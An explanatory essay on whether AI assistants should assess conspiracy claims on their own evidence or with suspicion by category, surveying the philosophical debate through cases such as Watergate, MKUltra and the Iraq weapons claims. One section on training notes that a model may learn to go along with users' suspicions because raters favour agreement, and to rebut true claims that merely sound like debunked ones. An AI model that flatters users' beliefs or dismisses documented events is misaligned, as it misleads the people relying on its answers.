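# Should AI assistants judge conspiracy claims case by case or by category?

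## What is a conspiracy theory, and what does judging it by category mean?

Most philosophers who study conspiracy theories define one as any explanation of an event as the result of a conspiracy. Some of these explanations are true and many are nonsense. Philosophers disagree about whether each should be judged on its own evidence, or whether the whole class, or some part of it, deserves suspicion from the start. AI assistants, the chat programs built on large language models, face the same choice when someone asks about an alleged conspiracy.

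A user might ask an assistant whether the CIA drugged people without their knowledge, or whether the white trails behind aircraft are poison. In both cases, the allegation is that a government secretly exposed its own citizens to something harmful and then kept quiet. The CIA did give LSD to unwitting people, in a programme called MKUltra, but nobody has produced good evidence that the trails, which believers call "chemtrails", are anything but condensed water.

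An assistant answers an enormous number of people and can investigate very little for itself, so a single rule for both questions has some appeal. A rule like "treat stories of secret government poisoning as false" is easy to apply and probably right more often than not, but an assistant that followed it would also deny the CIA's documented crime. That mistake is a false dismissal, which means treating a true or still open conspiracy claim as baseless. The opposite rule, to keep an open mind about all such stories, would avoid that mistake but leave the user wondering whether the government is poisoning people from the sky. This second mistake is a false endorsement, which means presenting a baseless claim as true or as a live possibility.

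### The neutral sense and the everyday one

A conspiracy is a secret plan by two or more people, usually to do something harmful or forbidden. Philosophers differ slightly on that last condition. Pigden, in *Complots of Mischief*, requires that the plan or the action be morally suspect, at least to some people. Nobody says that Mazda's executives conspired to release a new model, even if they kept it secret, but one might say it of the Ford executives who released the Pinto, a car prone to explode when rear-ended. The philosopher M R. X. Dentith drops the requirement and counts planning a surprise party as a conspiracy.

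Other writers most often start from the definition in Keeley's *Of Conspiracy Theories* (1999), where a conspiracy theory is a proposed explanation of a historical event that gives a significant causal role to a relatively small group of people acting in secret. The conspirators need not be all-powerful; Keeley argues that they need secrecy because other people would stop them if they acted openly. Fitting this definition does not count against a theory. Keeley's main example is the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168 people. Prosecutors held that Timothy McVeigh planned it with Terry Nichols and Michael Fortier, so the official account (the explanation that governments, courts, inquiries or recognised experts give) is a conspiracy theory. So is a popular rival story, in which federal agents were watching the plotters, hoping to repair their agency's reputation with a dramatic last-minute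 arrest, but lost track of them.

Pigden accepts the consequence that every historically literate person is a conspiracy theorist on a grand scale, since history books are full of plots that no one seriously doubts. Dentith defines a conspiracy theory as any explanation of an event that cites a conspiracy as a salient cause. Dentith and Tsapos (2024) note in *Why We Should Talk about Generalism and Particularism* that David Coady, Kurtis Hagen and Patrick Brooks, who also favour a neutral definition, add that a conspiracy theory must conflict with an official account. Their definition excludes the al-Qaeda explanation of 9/11 but includes the "inside job" explanation. They still deny that conflict with an official account is enough to justify dismissing a theory.

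Ordinary speakers mostly use "conspiracy theory" as a disparaging term. Boudry (2022), in *Why We Should Be Suspicious of Conspiracy Theories*, observes that people apply the label to conspiracy beliefs they reject but not to those they hold, so someone who thinks the moon landing was faked will not call that a conspiracy theory. Dictionary definitions can leave out this disapproval. Tsapos, in *Dimensions of Conspiracy*, argues that speakers often use the phrase precisely to dismiss somebody, but the Merriam-Webster entry he quotes mentions a secret plot by usually powerful conspirators without indicating disapproval.

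Napolitano and Reuter (2021), in *What is a Conspiracy Theory?*, tested this in five studies. In the first, they asked 50 people to name three conditions that something must meet to be a conspiracy theory. Between 66 and 74 per cent of participants, depending on which of three coders classified the answers, criticised such theories in terms such as "untrue", "no evidence" or "far-fetched". About a third used stronger words, such as "crazy". Eleven people mentioned a cover-up, and only four mentioned a conspiracy, the one element that philosophers' definitions share.

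In the second study, participants were told that a woman called Maria had described a theory as either a conspiracy theory or a scientific theory, and were asked how Maria felt about it. On a scale from −3 to 3, the average answer was −1.06 for the conspiracy theory and +1.29 for the scientific theory. The third study examined 68,640 Reddit comments from late December 2019 to April 2020. Of the 50 adjectives that most often came directly before "conspiracy theory", 25 were negative and 8 were positive. For plain "theory", 6 were negative and 13 were positive. "Crazy" was the most common adjective for conspiracy theories, though "good" came second. This is weaker evidence about the term's meaning than it looks, since people may write "crazy conspiracy theory" because they think most of the famous ones are crazy.

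The last two studies are more telling because they test whether the label depends on there being a conspiracy. In one, a character says that aliens built an Inca temple, that everyone knew it at the time, and that the evidence was lost over the centuries. Nobody in this story conspires, yet participants on average found "conspiracy theory" a fitting description (1.25 on the same scale). They did not find it fitting when the builders were a neighbouring people, the Chancas. Adding a deliberate cover-up raised the ratings, so the presence of a conspiracy does affect how well people think the label fits. Napolitano and Reuter also concede that some participants may have assumed a cover-up in the alien story even though it mentioned none.

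The other experiment used a version of Watergate set in 1980s Argentina. In every condition, the claim was that the president had ordered a break-in at a political party's building and tried to hide it, which is a conspiracy theory in the neutral sense whether or not it is true. Participants mostly declined to call it a conspiracy theory if they learned it was true, but mostly agreed to if they learned it was false. Napolitano and Reuter report that it made no significant difference whether most Argentinians believed the claim. However, the test statistic they print (6.10) is too large for the p-value beside it (0.130), so one of them is presumably a misprint and the result is weak evidence.

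These were small samples of English speakers recruited online, and Napolitano and Reuter do not expect the findings to hold for every language or period. They also find that around a third of people use the term mainly to describe. Still, the pattern is consistent enough that an assistant should expect most users to take "that is a conspiracy theory" as a verdict on the claim, and some to take it as only a description. It is less clear whether the label changes what people believe. Experiments by Michael Wood in 2016 found no drop in belief when a claim carried the label, but Napolitano and Reuter note that Wood's main comparison was with "corruption allegation", which is not a neutral phrase, and that the test story was a fairly plausible political scandal.

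Napolitano and Reuter would keep "conspiracy theory" for claims with defective support and use "conspiratorial explanation" for the rest. This is reasonable for public debate but awkward here, because defining conspiracy theories as badly supported settles by definition whether to be suspicious of them. Research can narrow its focus in the same way. Tagand, Muller and colleagues (2026) note that work on conspiracy mentality, the disposition to see conspiracies, has concentrated on unwarranted claims and neglected warranted ones. Below, "conspiracy theory" has the neutral sense unless labeled "pejorative".

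### Case by case, or by class

Joel Buenting and Jason Taylor named the two positions in 2010. They define generalism as the view that one can assess how rational conspiracy theories are "without considering particular conspiracy theories", and that thinking in terms of conspiracies is irrational in itself. Particularism denies that anyone can assess this without considering the particular theories. A generalist in this original sense could answer both of the user's questions without looking up anything about the CIA or aircraft.

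Hardly anyone would now defend that view if "conspiracy theory" is defined neutrally. Boudry, a moderate generalist, says generalism is obviously false if the term covers every account of a conspiracy, since history contains so many real ones. Generalists today defend a milder view. A talk abstract from the July 2026 conference of the Australasian Association of Philosophy, AAP (2026), describes their usual position as scepticism held before considering a theory's particular merits, which can overturn it. So generalism here means the view that conspiracy theories deserve some suspicion as a class, before anyone examines the particular evidence. A narrower version, sub-category generalism, attaches the suspicion only to conspiracy theories with certain identifiable features.

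Particularism has been the majority view among philosophers for most of the debate. In *Some Conspiracy Theories*, Dentith (2023) calls it the consensus of the first generation of work and treats the generalism of Quassim Cassam, Keith Harris and Giulia Napolitano as a more recent challenge. Some philosophers suspect that the dispute is only about words, but Dentith and Tsapos deny this.

*Sub-Category Generalism About Conspiracy Theories* (Noordhof, 2025) divides particularism into two theses. The positive thesis is that people should assess each conspiracy theory on its evidence. The negative thesis is that they should not draw any conclusion about whether to believe a theory from the fact that it is a conspiracy theory. A generalist can easily accept the positive thesis, because if good evidence can overcome suspicion, someone has to check whether it does in each case. The two views conflict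 when the particularist says that *only* the evidence for and against a theory should count, which rules out holding a theory to a higher standard because of its category.

Noordhof thinks that some features of conspiracy theories cast doubt on how a person came to believe in the alleged plot. These features can be a reason to doubt the belief even though they aren't evidence about the plot itself. Noordhof compares this to tiredness. Suppose someone learns that they worked out an answer while exhausted, and that exhaustion makes people overconfident. They then have a reason to trust the answer less, although their tiredness is not evidence about the question.

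The two sides will often reach the same answer. A particularist and a generalist who read the CIA's records will both conclude that the drugging happened. They disagree when the evidence is thin or nobody has had time to examine it, which is often an assistant's situation. The generalist then treats the fact that a claim is a conspiracy theory as a reason to doubt it, and the particularist does not.

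### Base rates, priors and the weight of evidence

A base rate is the share of claims in a given class that are true. A prior is the probability that someone gives to a claim before weighing its particular evidence. The base rate is an obvious source for a prior, but it depends heavily on which class is chosen. The claim about the CIA belongs among stories of governments secretly poisoning their citizens, where true cases are presumably rare. It also belongs among allegations of unethical CIA experiments during the Cold War, where true cases are much more common.

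The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Ordinary aircraft trails can last an hour in cold, humid air, so a photograph of a trail that lasted that long is roughly as probable whether or not the trail contains poison, and it should not change anyone's view much. An agency's denial is often not much better as evidence, since guilty and innocent agencies both issue denials. An authentic internal memorandum that describes giving drugs to unwitting subjects is much stronger evidence, because it is very hard to explain unless somebody planned or did such a thing.

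A claim with a low prior needs stronger evidence before it becomes believable, but enough evidence will overturn any prior except zero. Flatly dismissing claims by category comes uncomfortably close to giving them a prior of zero. The generalist says that being a conspiracy theory should lower a claim's prior, the sub-category generalist says that only certain features should lower it, and the particularist says that being a conspiracy theory should not affect it at all.

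### Where an assistant's habits come from

Developers first train a model to predict the next word across a vast quantity of text, and the model learns the associations in that text, so no single person decides how suspicious an assistant will be. The Reddit comments show some of these associations. If "crazy" appears before "conspiracy theory" many thousands of times in the training text, the model may well also associate "crazy" with a true claim that gets called a conspiracy theory.

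In the next stage of training, people, or other models working from written criteria, compare possible replies, and the model becomes more likely to give the preferred kind. If the training questions include many about faked moon landings and few about real conspiracies such as Watergate, firm rebuttal will nearly always get a high rating, and the model may learn to rebut any claim that sounds similar. It may also learn to go along with a user's suspicions, because people who rate replies tend to like agreement.

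A developer's rule such as "do not promote conspiracy theories" is sensible enough if the term is meant pejoratively, but if it means any theory that involves a conspiracy, the rule also forbids promoting the accepted account of 9/11, in which al-Qaeda members conspired to carry out the attacks. Unless the developer says which sense applies, the model will follow its earlier training and probably read the term pejoratively.

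Web search should help most, because it can find evidence about the particular case. But judgment by category can also affect the search before the assistant reads any pages. The search system may favour some kinds of source, and a query containing the word "debunked" will mostly find debunkings. Only testing can show how much this affects a given assistant.

### Four kinds of claim

Sorting claims by the state of their evidence is more useful to an assistant than sorting them by whether they mention a plot. A documented conspiracy is one that public records, courts, inquiries or confessions have established, such as Watergate or the Iran-Contra affair. A baseless claim, such as the claim that aircraft trails are poisoned, has no good evidence for it and usually has strong evidence against it. A claim is open when competent investigators still disagree about it or the record is incomplete,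 and emerging when the event is so recent that little is known yet.

Similar conspiracy claims can be of different kinds, so giving all "Covid conspiracy theories" the same verdict would lead to mistakes. According to Boudry, reputable authorities reject the theory that someone designed the Covid-19 virus as a weapon. The claim that officials in China concealed a laboratory accident is more open, because intelligence agencies have disagreed about where the virus came from and important records are missing.

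A conspiracy theory can also become more or less credible over time. Keeley's 1999 list of well-known conspiracy theories included both the story that HIV came out of biological warfare research and the claim that the US National Security Agency monitored and recorded all transatlantic communications. The HIV story has only become weaker since then. The NSA claim was still an exaggeration after Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013, but by then a very large part of what it alleged was on the record.

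Putting a claim into one of the first three kinds requires examining at least some of the evidence, so the scheme does not settle the argument in the generalist's favor in advance. Emerging claims are harder to classify because there is little evidence yet, and the official account may be no more reliable than its rivals. Just after the Oklahoma City bombing, investigators suspected terrorists from the Middle East. In London, authorities detained an American citizen from Oklahoma, strip-searched him and sent him home in shackles before ruling him out. Both the official suspicion and the account that eventually held up in court were conspiracy theories, and an assistant that passed on the official suspicion that day would have misled its users.

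## Why judge each conspiracy claim on its own evidence?

Particularists usually begin with the many real conspiracies in history. Anyone who refused on principle to believe in conspiracies would have to reject much of what historians know, so the involvement of a conspiracy is not in itself a reason to disbelieve a theory. Charles Pigden made this argument in 1995 against the philosopher of science Karl Popper, who had attacked "the conspiracy theory of society" in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945).

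### Popper's target and Pigden's reply

Popper meant the view that we explain a social phenomenon by finding the people who wanted it and conspired to bring it about. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conspiracy Theories* recounts that he accepted that conspiracies happen but thought few succeed, since few things turn out exactly as anyone intended. He wanted social scientists to explain the consequences that nobody foresaw.

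Popper rejected the theory that conspiracies explain everything that happens in society and that conspirators always get what they planned. Pigden (1995), in *Popper Revisited, or What Is Wrong with Conspiracy Theories?*, agrees that this theory is false but says that no sane person holds it. Even politicians who see plots everywhere do not believe it, because they hatch counterplots, which would be pointless if plots could not fail. Rejecting this extreme theory does not settle how common conspiracies are or whether one caused a given event.

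Popper's remark that few conspiracies succeed might still support a milder suspicion of conspiracy claims. Pigden answers that a failed conspiracy is still a conspiracy, and that plenty succeed. Every coup requires one. In 1688, for example, English noblemen secretly invited William of Orange to England, and James II's leading officers deserted to him by prior arrangement.

Popper claimed in 1948 that conspiracies are not very frequent and do not change the character of social life, though elsewhere he called Lenin's revolution and Hitler's war conspiracies. Pigden thinks the principle that conspiracies rarely have large effects is odd as well as false. Some people allege that Ronald Reagan's 1980 campaign conspired with Iran to delay the release of American hostages until after the election. On this principle, someone who thinks the hostages cost Jimmy Carter the presidency should doubt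 the story, while someone who thinks they made no difference need not, even though both have the same evidence about whether anyone struck a deal.

Another argument for suspicion is that explanations without a conspiracy are simpler, since a conspiracy needs people, resources and secrecy. Pigden's counterexample is COINTELPRO, an FBI programme of the 1950s and 1960s against supposed subversives, in which agents sent anonymous letters to break up activists' marriages. A husband who preferred the simpler explanation, that a spiteful acquaintance had written the letter, would have been wrong. The example is a good warning about trusting simpler explanations, but it does little to refute the argument. COINTELPRO was secret until 1971, so the husband had little reason to suspect the FBI, and for most anonymous letters the acquaintance would still be the better guess.

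Pigden's method is clearest in an example from 1727. George II, newly king, put off naming a prime minister while rival factions in Parliament competed to vote him a larger income. Somebody at court may have planned the delay, or the king may just have dithered. Pigden sees no reason to favour the second explanation before checking the evidence, and suggests looking for memoranda and overheard conversations. In a footnote he reports finding some evidence in the Duke of Newcastle's papers, which record Robert Walpole, supposedly in disgrace, discussing the royal income with the king the day after news of the old king's death reached England.

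### Watergate, stage by stage

Watergate, where the evidence came out gradually, is the particularists' favourite example. On 17 June 1972 police arrested five men inside the Democratic Party's offices in the Watergate building in Washington. One of them, James McCord, ran security for President Nixon's re-election committee. At that point an observer had reason enough to suspect somebody in the campaign, but very little evidence about whether the president was involved.

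By the autumn, reporters had traced campaign money to a burglar's bank account, and a grand jury had indicted two former White House aides along with the burglars. A conspiracy involving the campaign was now the best explanation. The evidence did not yet justify certainty that Nixon himself was covering it up, although he had joined the cover-up six days after the arrests.

In 1973 McCord told the trial judge that witnesses had lied and that the defendants had been pressured to keep quiet. John Dean, Nixon's former counsel, testified to a Senate committee that the president had taken part in the cover-up. Another former aide revealed that Nixon taped his conversations. Nixon fought to keep the tapes, and on 20 October, as the Claremont Review of Books recounts, he fired Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor leading the investigation. Nixon might have defended the tapes on principle even if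 he was innocent, but he had a much stronger motive to do so if he was guilty. By then it was reasonable to believe the accusation and still allow for some doubt.

The Supreme Court ordered Nixon to surrender the tapes in July 1974. On the recording of 23 June 1972, he approves a plan to have the CIA obstruct the FBI's investigation. He resigned within days of the recording's release. Pigden remarks on how ordinary the language is ("Right, fine"). He thinks people can slip into a conspiracy without noticing because they expect conspiracies to involve oaths and passwords.

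To take invented numbers, suppose that a particularist began by giving the claim about Nixon's part in the cover-up a 10 per cent chance, and that a generalist, suspicious of conspiracy theories in general, gave it 1 per cent. Suppose also that the evidence of 1972 was five times as probable if the claim was true as if it was false, the evidence of 1973 twenty times and the tape a thousand times. After 1972 the particularist is at about 36 per cent and the generalist at 5. After 1973 they are at 92 and 50, and after the tape both are above 99. A generalist who responds to evidence eventually reaches the same conclusion, but is still undecided when the particularist is fairly confident, and in politics a year's delay can matter a good deal.

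Watergate also led to false conspiracy theories. According to History News Network's *Watergate Fueled Conspiracy Theories, Too*, Nixon's defenders used conspiracy theories of their own to explain the scandal away. Distrusting conspiracy theories as a rule would not have helped people choose between the accusation and that defence, because both alleged a conspiracy.

### What the history can refute

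The obvious objection is that no careful generalist denies any of this. In *Why We Should Stop Talking about Generalism and Particularism*, Boudry and Napolitano (2023) report that they have never met a psychologist or social scientist who rejected particularism once the neutral definition was clear. Buenting and Taylor listed the philosopher Steve Clarke as a generalist, but in 2002 Clarke had already called Watergate a conspiracy theory that was rational to accept.

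Pigden anticipated this objection. He argues that a platitude is worth defending if people deny it in practice, as they do whenever they dismiss an allegation simply for being a conspiracy theory. His example is Sir Robert Armstrong, Britain's cabinet secretary, who testified at the trial over *Spycatcher*, a former intelligence officer's memoir. A lawyer suggested that the government had secretly let a friendly writer publish an earlier book on the same scandal. Armstrong replied, "It is a very ingenious conspiracy theory and it is quite untrue." Pigden thinks the lawyer was probably right. Kurtis Hagen, quoted in Hill's *Particularism and the Conventional Wisdom* (2024), similarly says that generalism is everywhere as an unstated assumption. So the argument answers a view that people do hold in politics and ordinary talk, but it is much weaker against a philosopher who accepts that Watergate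 was a conspiracy and says only that conspiracy theories should start with a low prior.

The argument has a gap when used against that philosopher, because we can't infer what share of conspiracy theories are true from the number of real conspiracies. There could have been thousands of real plots and still a hundred false theories for every true one. Dentith replies in *Some Conspiracy Theories* that the false theories people have in mind are mostly ones that somebody investigated and rejected, so they are a poor guide to the rest. That is fair, but history books have the opposite bias because they mostly record plots that somebody managed to prove, so neither the rejected theories nor the proven plots are a representative sample.

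Coady (2021) says that thinking of conspiracy theories as typically false is like treating phrenology as a typical scientific theory. This is a useful reminder that examples can mislead, but scientists discard most bad hypotheses before the public hears of them, and nobody does the same for conspiracy theories.

Clarke directs a sharper version of the argument at generalists who say that Watergate was never a "mere" conspiracy theory. Charles Sturt University's *When conspiracy theorists win; study examines conspiracy theories* (2024) summarises his view that theories which are now official often began as speculation that people dismissed as "mere" conspiracy theories. Besides Watergate, he cites the Mountain Meadows massacre of 1857, in which a Mormon militia in Utah killed a wagon train of emigrants and tried to blame local Paiutes. He thinks early versions of the true story had no more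 to recommend them than other speculative "false flag" theories that people rightly ignore.

A generalist could say that a theory counts as a conspiracy theory only until enough evidence accumulates. Clarke answers that few generalists want this definition, because it would stop them from dismissing conspiracy theories outright. He seems right, but his example also helps the generalists. If the early versions had nothing special to recommend them, people at the time had a reason not to rule them out but no good reason to believe them.

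### Official accounts

David Coady's definition of a conspiracy theory requires it to conflict with an official account. He argues that this conflict does not discredit the theory, because authorities lie and make mistakes. In *Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule on Conspiracy Theories*, Coady (2018) adds that many conspiracy theories are true, justified or beneficial. He accuses Sunstein and Vermeule, two legal scholars who had proposed "cures" for conspiracy theories, of shifting between different meanings of "conspiracy theory".

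Governments also spread false conspiracy theories. Shields (2022), in *Rethinking conspiracy theories*, argues that the theories dominant institutions promote are by far the most harmful, and that generalists neglect them because they take their examples from outsiders. People with recognised expertise and prestigious backing often create these theories, and mainstream political ideologies are at least as responsible for them as extremist ones. If Shields is right, the usual picture of the conspiracy theorist as an amateur extremist comes from badly chosen cases.

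Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American and British governments claimed that Saddam Hussein's officials were secretly keeping banned weapons and hiding them from inspectors. This was a conspiracy theory in the neutral sense, and it was false. Coady's definition would not count it as one because it was the official account. That seems a drawback if the aim is to hold governments and their critics to the same standard.

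Dentith (2022), in *Avoiding the Stereotyping of the Philosophy of Conspiracy Theories*, goes further, saying George W. Bush and Tony Blair knew there was no good evidence for the weapons. Britain's Chilcot inquiry was more cautious, finding in 2016 that the government had relied on flawed intelligence and presented it with unjustified certainty. This finding is enough to support Shields's point, which does not require anyone to have lied.

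A generalist can grant all these cases and still say that official accounts are usually right. A fallible account can still count as evidence, and most people have no better source on most subjects. Dentith concedes much of this in *Some Conspiracy Theories*, agreeing that we should reject a conspiracy theory when it conflicts with genuine epistemic authorities, meaning people or bodies that really know the subject. But it is hard to tell these from authorities that merely hold office. Keith Harris assumes that the recognised authorities in modern societies are generally reliable, and Dentith objects that he gives no data to support this.

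"The official account" is often several accounts. During Watergate the White House denied wrongdoing while the FBI, the courts and Congress, which were just as official, collected evidence against it. It makes more sense to ask how a particular body knows what it claims, whether it has something to hide and how often it has been right before. This still means judging by source, but more carefully than trusting whatever is official.

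### What suspicion might discourage

Some conspiracies come to light only because somebody pursues a hunch before there is much evidence for it. If people learn to look down on such hunches, fewer will pursue them, and conspirators will find it easier to dismiss awkward questions. Hayward (2021) argues in *Conspiracy theory* that using the term pejoratively discourages legitimate inquiry. Basham complains in *Conspiracy Theory Particularism, Both Moral and Epistemic, Versus Generalism* that generalism "tells us what to think before we've thought about it". He claims that case-by-case judgment has a good record of both exposing conspiracies and undermining faulty theories about them.

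Pigden thinks that Popper's critique has given real conspirators a respectable smokescreen. He also thinks that scepticism about conspiracies has led historians into error. His example, which he qualifies with "if Pipes is to be believed", comes from the historian Richard Pipes, who complained that colleagues in the 1960s had come to regard the Bolshevik seizure of power as a mass revolution from below, partly because they assumed that large events cannot have small causes.

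Dentith (2021), in *Debunking conspiracy theories*, argues that Watergate might never have come to light if people had believed Nixon's claim that the allegations were just conspiracy theories. That is possible, but police caught the burglars in the act, so investigators had a crime to work on from the first night. In *Sniffing out media myths* (2010), the media historian W. Joseph Campbell rejects the popular story that two newspaper reporters brought Nixon down and credits the FBI, Congress and the Supreme Court. These bodies could compel people to testify or hand over documents, and a general prejudice against conspiracy theories would probably not have stopped them.

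Dentith's other case is Iraq, where Bush and Blair supposedly dismissed worries about the weapons evidence as outrageous conspiracy theories. Scott Hill looked for evidence of this and found none. In the 2022 reply, Dentith quoted Blair's remark of 6 March 2003 that "there is always a conspiracy theory", which was about the suggestion that the war was for oil. Blair was discussing the motive for the war rather than the weapons evidence, and he also gave reasons, saying that Britain exported oil and that the United Nations could control Iraq's. Dentith explains this by saying that Blair preferred to argue about oil because doubts about the weapons were harder to answer. That may well be true, but it supports a narrower claim than the original one.

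Even if suspicion discourages inquiry, that doesn't mean conspiracy theories deserve a higher prior. A detective can follow up a lead that she gives a 5 per cent chance, because missing a murderer would be serious. Dentith makes a similar point in *Some Conspiracy Theories*, that we should take conspiracy theories seriously as a precaution even if few turn out to be warranted. A generalist can accept that too. The argument from consequences strongly supports further investigation, but gives little reason to believe a theory in the meantime.

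### Investigating instead of debunking

Debunking a claim means exposing it as false, so Dentith argues that anyone who sets out to debunk a conspiracy theory has assumed it is false before investigating it. Most scientific hypotheses also fail, but scientists do not usually describe testing them as debunking. Dentith describes a "Debunker's Fallacy" of explaining even obvious collusion as coincidence, and uses Coady's term "coincidence theorists" for people who do this.

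Researchers can prejudge the matter in the same way through their choice of examples. They often cite David Icke, who believes that shape-shifting lizards run the world. Dentith points out that Icke is famous partly because he is unusual, and that refuting him will not impress people who suspect something quite different.

Many people say "debunked" only after an honest investigation, and Dentith does not much object to that. Replacing the word would also achieve little if investigators kept their old assumptions. The article's proposal for organising investigations is more useful. It borrows the idea of a community of inquiry from the philosophers John Dewey and C. S. Peirce. Academics, police investigators, lawyers, journalists and members of the public would examine a claim together, and the group should include people who initially believe it, doubt it and are undecided. They could work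 in private to avoid publicising a dubious accusation, provided that they published their evidence and methods. If they could not agree, they would issue majority and minority reports so that outsiders could see where they disagreed.

Dentith's precedent is the commission that Dewey led in the 1930s to examine the Moscow trials, in which Stalin's courts had convicted his opponents of plotting to bring Leon Trotsky back to power. Dewey and ten others, including historians, journalists and a criminologist, concluded that the trials were a sham and that no such plot existed. The commission is a good example of careful investigation refuting a government's conspiracy theory, but a weaker example of mixed membership winning general trust, since one member, the journalist Carleton Beals, resigned and complained that the inquiry was too friendly to Trotsky.

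### Who can investigate everything?

A commission of eleven people took months to examine one set of trials, while anyone with an internet connection can invent a new conspiracy theory in a minute. Particularists partly answer this problem by saying that a community of inquiry can divide the work and others can then rely on its findings. Using the example of fluoride in the water supply, Dentith says the earlier findings are enough if someone revives an old claim with the old arguments. If there is new evidence, the claim should be investigated again, though more quickly.

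This deals with repeated claims, but most people still need some attitude towards a new claim before anyone has examined it. They could suspend judgment, though nobody can give equal attention to every accusation. Particularists allow some judgment in advance. Dentith argues that Romanians have good reason to suspect more corruption and conspiracy after decades of both under successive governments, and that failing to suspect would be a fault in a society where conspiracies are routine. Basham also treats the prior probability of conspiracy in a given society as important.

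Anyone who concedes that a country's record can make a conspiracy theory more credible before anyone examines the particular evidence should also accept that the record of a kind of theory can make one less credible. A particularist might answer that Romania's history is evidence about how Romanian officials behave, whereas the mere fact that a theory involves a conspiracy is not evidence of anything. That is a reasonable answer to someone who distrusts all conspiracy theories equally, but a weaker one to someone who distrusts a narrower kind with a long record of failure. Patrick Stokes has tried to defend a position between particularism and generalism, which he calls "reluctant particularism" or "defeasible generalism", though Basham regards it as generalism and rejects it.

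### Is particularism the majority view?

Most philosophers who write about conspiracy theories almost certainly favor judging each claim on its own evidence, a view called particularism. Even its opponents say so. Boudry called it the dominant view in 2022, and a year later Boudry and Napolitano found self-identified particularists "clearly in the majority", though they describe their method as a rough head count. The field is also small. Clarke, in *Two problems with the generalist-particularist distinction in the Philosophy of Conspiracy Theory*, recalls that in 2006 a slim volume could hold contributions from all six analytic philosophers who had published on the subject. Many more have published on it since, but they are still specialists who chose the topic, so their majority is weak evidence of what philosophers in general think.

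It is harder to say whether researchers in other fields disagree with the philosophers. Dentith writes that the philosophers' consensus conflicts with the one in other fields, where academics at least appear to treat conspiracy beliefs as mad, bad or dangerous. But the same article describes work in sociology, anthropology, political science, religious studies and communication as closer to particularism, and notes that some prominent psychologists now cite the philosophers with approval. Boudry and Napolitano think that social scientists who sound like generalists are mostly using a narrower definition, because they want to study unfounded and harmful beliefs. The popular contrast between particularist philosophers and generalist scientists is therefore doubtful, and counting how many researchers fall under each label will not show whether the two groups disagree.

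Philosophers were still debating the question in July 2026, when Clarke, Dentith and Pigden (2026) held a panel at the Australasian philosophy conference on why particularism seems dominant, whether non-philosophers are in fact generalists and whether there is a position in between. In a separate talk, Dentith (2026) argued that generalists who want to overturn the consensus must first describe particularism as its defenders do. That demand is fair, but generalists could make it too, because their opponents often refute a view that hardly anyone holds.

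Boudry and Napolitano want to drop the labels "generalist" and "particularist". They propose separating the dispute over definitions from the question of what bad conspiracy theories have in common. On that question, they distinguish "lumpers", who look for shared faults, from "splitters", who attend to differences, and they think that several particularists, including Pigden and Dentith, have become moderate lumpers. Dentith and Tsapos disagree. They say that particularists study groups of similar theories only to find out whether any feature of the group reliably shows that a theory is bad. They conclude that none does, though they add that the question is complicated.

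## Why treat conspiracy claims with suspicion from the start?

Generalists think some groups of conspiracy theories have features that count against them. They mostly argue from how many people would have to keep the secret, how long others have searched without finding anything, and what the relevant experts think.

### Distrust that keeps growing

According to Hagen's *A Bibliography and Brief History of the Philosophy of Conspiracy Theories* (2022), Keeley at first hoped to do for conspiracy theories what David Hume had done for miracles, but gave up because some conspiracy theories, unlike miracles, have turned out to be true. Keeley lists five marks of unwarranted theories: they contradict an official or obvious account, assume evil intentions, connect apparently unrelated events, concern well-guarded secrets and rely on "errant data". But theories about Watergate and the Iran-Contra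 affair have all five, so he concludes that no checklist can separate good conspiracy theories from bad ones in advance.

Errant data are facts that the official account leaves unexplained or that seem to contradict it. After the Oklahoma City bombing, early news reports suggested that the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms had received a warning, and reportedly none of its staff were in the building. McVeigh, supposedly a capable planner, drove away in a car without number plates. The theory that the bureau knew of the plot and framed McVeigh would explain all of this as well as the explosion, so it seems to explain more than the official account. Keeley thinks this advantage is mostly an illusion, because some of the reports about any event are wrong, and a theory that fits every report must also fit the wrong ones.

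Many critics complain that conspiracy theories are unfalsifiable. Some are self-sealing, meaning that believers treat missing or contrary evidence as further proof of the cover-up. Keeley thinks this is less unreasonable than it sounds, because conspirators try to hide, unlike neutrinos, which are just hard to detect. Nixon tried to hide, and an investigator who gave up at the first contrary evidence would have abandoned Watergate too early.

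Keeley thinks the trouble comes later, when investigations keep finding no evidence of a plot. The FBI investigated the bombing and reported no such plot, so a believer has to suppose that the FBI joined the cover-up and that reporters found out and kept quiet. A plot that began with a few agents now includes several agencies and much of the press, and each addition makes it less believable. The distrust also spreads to other subjects. Hardly anyone has personally checked that gold is an element, so people who stop trusting the institutions that check such things lose their reasons for believing almost anything. Keeley's extreme case is Holocaust denial. If conspirators could fake six million deaths, they could fake anything, which leaves the denier with little reason to believe that the Second World War happened.

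Basham replies that a cover-up does not need anyone to control it. He thinks some possible plots are too "toxic" for public institutions to investigate, let alone publicise. If he is right, a believer can explain the press's silence without claiming that the press is part of the conspiracy.

*On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) reports that Frederic Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors at the FBI's forensic laboratory in the 1990s about unsound tests, and they ignored him for years. But ignoring a whistleblower protects a secret only if everyone able to investigate is reluctant to do so. That is plausible for a scandal inside one organisation, but much less plausible for a faked moon landing, which the Soviet Union would have wanted to expose.

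Basham's reply does limit how far the distrust has to spread, since someone who thinks editors avoid one subject can still believe them on others. Keeley later agreed with him that unfalsifiability is a poor objection, but still doubted that anyone could secretly control large public institutions.

### The record of failed theories

Keith Harris argued in 2022 from the track record of conspiracy theories, which he defined narrowly. Under his definition, a conspiracy theory must allege a conspiracy and conflict with the consensus of the relevant epistemic authorities, meaning people and bodies with recognised credentials or positions in the subject. He does not require these authorities to be reliable. If they are divided and a substantial number of them support an allegation, it does not count as a conspiracy theory.

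A claim can also enter or leave the class when the authorities change their minds about it. The allegation that the NSA was spying on Americans on a large scale left the class when the authorities accepted it. The report that Russian hackers had broken into the American power grid through a Vermont utility entered the class when the authorities stopped accepting it.

People have produced a vast number of conspiracy theories, many of them about trivial things. When the container ship *Ever Given* blocked the Suez Canal in 2021, some linked it to Hillary Clinton. When Donald Trump gave his farewell address in front of 17 flags, some QAnon followers took the number as a signal, because Q is the 17th letter of the alphabet. Others said Joe Biden had been replaced by a hologram, a clone or the actor James Woods. Harris infers that nearly all such theories have been false, so a new one should start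 with a low prior probability, which good evidence can still overcome. He models this on an argument in the philosophy of science that today's scientific theories are probably false because most past ones were.

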